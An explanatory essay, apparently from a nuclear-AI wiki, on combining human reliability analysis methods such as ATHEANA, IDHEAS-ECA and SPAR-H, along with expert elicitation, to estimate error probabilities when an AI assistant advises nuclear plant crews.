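Suppose two teams each find 20 ways for the assistant to mislead a crew, 8 of which both teams find. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 8 = 50. Together the teams have found 32, so about 18 are missing. The true total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all failures are equally easy to find, and both teams will tend to find the obvious ones. Even so, this estimate is better evidence of how complete the analyses are than either team's assurance that it was thorough.

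The two teams could start from different points. According to *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Boring, 2014), nuclear analysts usually start with equipment failures and deduce how people might contribute to them, whereas human-factors analysts start with the task. For an assistant, one team could begin with "injection lost" and work back to the advice that might cause it, while the other went through the conversation step by step. Any failure that only one team found would show what the other had missed because of where it started.

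Regulators can at least check that a qualitative analysis was done properly. The COMAH Competent Authority publishes criteria that its inspectors use to rate sites. The site should have studied the task on the plant itself, identified failures with a recognised method, and examined the conditions that make them more likely. Its safeguards should match the types of failure found. The people who do the task should take an active part, with a facilitator who is competent in HRA. The last requirement can be hard to meet because, in the authority's experience, a lack of human factors expertise is a significant barrier at these sites. These criteria all concern how the analysts worked, so a site could meet them all and still miss an error that later causes an accident.

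### Combining the methods

A plant can use both a qualitative list and a human error probability. *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, another page of the nuclear AI wiki, proposes using three methods in turn. The first, ATHEANA, finds the dangerous situations. IDHEAS-ECA, the newer method from NRC staff, then shows how the crew's thinking would fail in each, and SPAR-H provides the probability for the risk model.

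Hildebrandt and Arigi describe how IDHEAS-ECA divides human performance into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. Each has its own failure modes, and the analyst rates 20 performance influencing factors. The method produces an HEP as well. With Pₜ for the chance of running out of time and P꜀ for the chance of a failure in one of the functions,

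HEP = 1 − (1 − Pₜ)(1 − P꜀).

Separating P꜀ from Pₜ is useful because an assistant may improve one and worsen the other. In an invented example, good advice lowers P꜀ from 0.10 to 0.06, but the time spent typing and reading raises Pₜ from 0.02 to 0.08. The HEP then rises from 0.118 to 0.135, even though the crew thinks more clearly. An analyst would therefore need to examine the time the assistant takes as well as the quality of its advice.

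An analyst could enter most of the wrong advice in the table under IDHEAS-ECA's understanding function without extending the method, because the advice would do harm by changing what the crew believes about the plant. The wiki page describes IDHEAS-ECA as the most natural method to extend to AI because its teamwork function already covers interaction within a crew. That reason is debatable, since Hildebrandt and Arigi call the function coordination between teams, and a terminal on the supervisor's desk is not really a second team.

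It is doubtful that SPAR-H adds information as the last step. The advice to isolate A could come in two different contexts. In one, B's radiation monitor is working and its reading contradicts the advice within a minute. In the other, the monitor has failed and A's level is rising as well. An analyst who has followed the first two steps knows that the crew will probably recover in the first context and probably won't in the second. The natural SPAR-H rating for both is a misleading interface, which gives an HEP of 0.83 each time and loses that distinction. The analyst could choose different ratings to keep the two apart, but the difference would then come from the analyst's judgement, and SPAR-H would only convert that judgement into a number.

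The format has some value, because the plant's risk model may already contain many SPAR-H values. But the first two methods can supply an HEP themselves. ATHEANA's qualitative part ends after the seventh of nine steps, and analysts estimate probabilities in the eighth, so the wiki page understates how quantitative the method is when it calls it "qualitative to semi-quantitative". The NRC recommends assembling three to six experts, preferably including operators and trainers, with a facilitator who asks for their evidence before any figures. Each expert then gives the highest and lowest credible HEPs for the context and the most likely one, and the group settles on a combined distribution. As a guide, "likely to fail" corresponds to about 0.5 and "unlikely" to about 0.01.

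The analysts weight the result for each context by how often that context occurs. In the NRC's example, the ordinary context occurs 90% of the time and a more difficult one 10%. The crew may fail to start a form of emergency cooling, with probability 0.01 in the ordinary context and 0.1 in the difficult one, or may stop it too early, with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.01. The total is

0.9 × (0.01 + 0.0001) + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.020.

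More than half of this number comes from the context that occurs a tenth of the time. Here the number gives the plant information that the list didn't, because the calculation preserves the contexts.

The NRC says that the experts need relevant experience or knowledge to draw on, which is an obstacle when a language model advises the crew. Operators and trainers know a great deal about tube ruptures, but they can have little idea how often a colleague would believe a wrong answer from an assistant they have never used in an emergency. Until they have watched crews use it in a simulator, their estimates would be guesses, however well the facilitator ran the meeting.

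The NRC's advice on when to use ATHEANA also suggests a different order. It assumes the plant already has estimates from a simpler method or from screening values, and recommends applying the full search to human failure events where a plausible change in the HEP would alter the results. If the HEP is already above about 0.3, searching for still worse contexts may add little to the calculation. SPAR-H would thus be more useful at the beginning, when the analyst needs a quick, rough value to decide which events deserve a week of several experts' time. For an assistant, the analyst should set that first value deliberately high.

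This order also makes updates easier. When the supplier replaces the language model, the assistant and the crew will still depend on the same level gauge, and the pump switch will still need a warning, but the share of wrong answers may change. After an update, the analysts could keep the list of plant conditions, test the new version on them, and re-estimate only the probabilities that depend on its answers. They should also repeat the search through the conversation, because people may ask the new version questions that nobody asked the old one.
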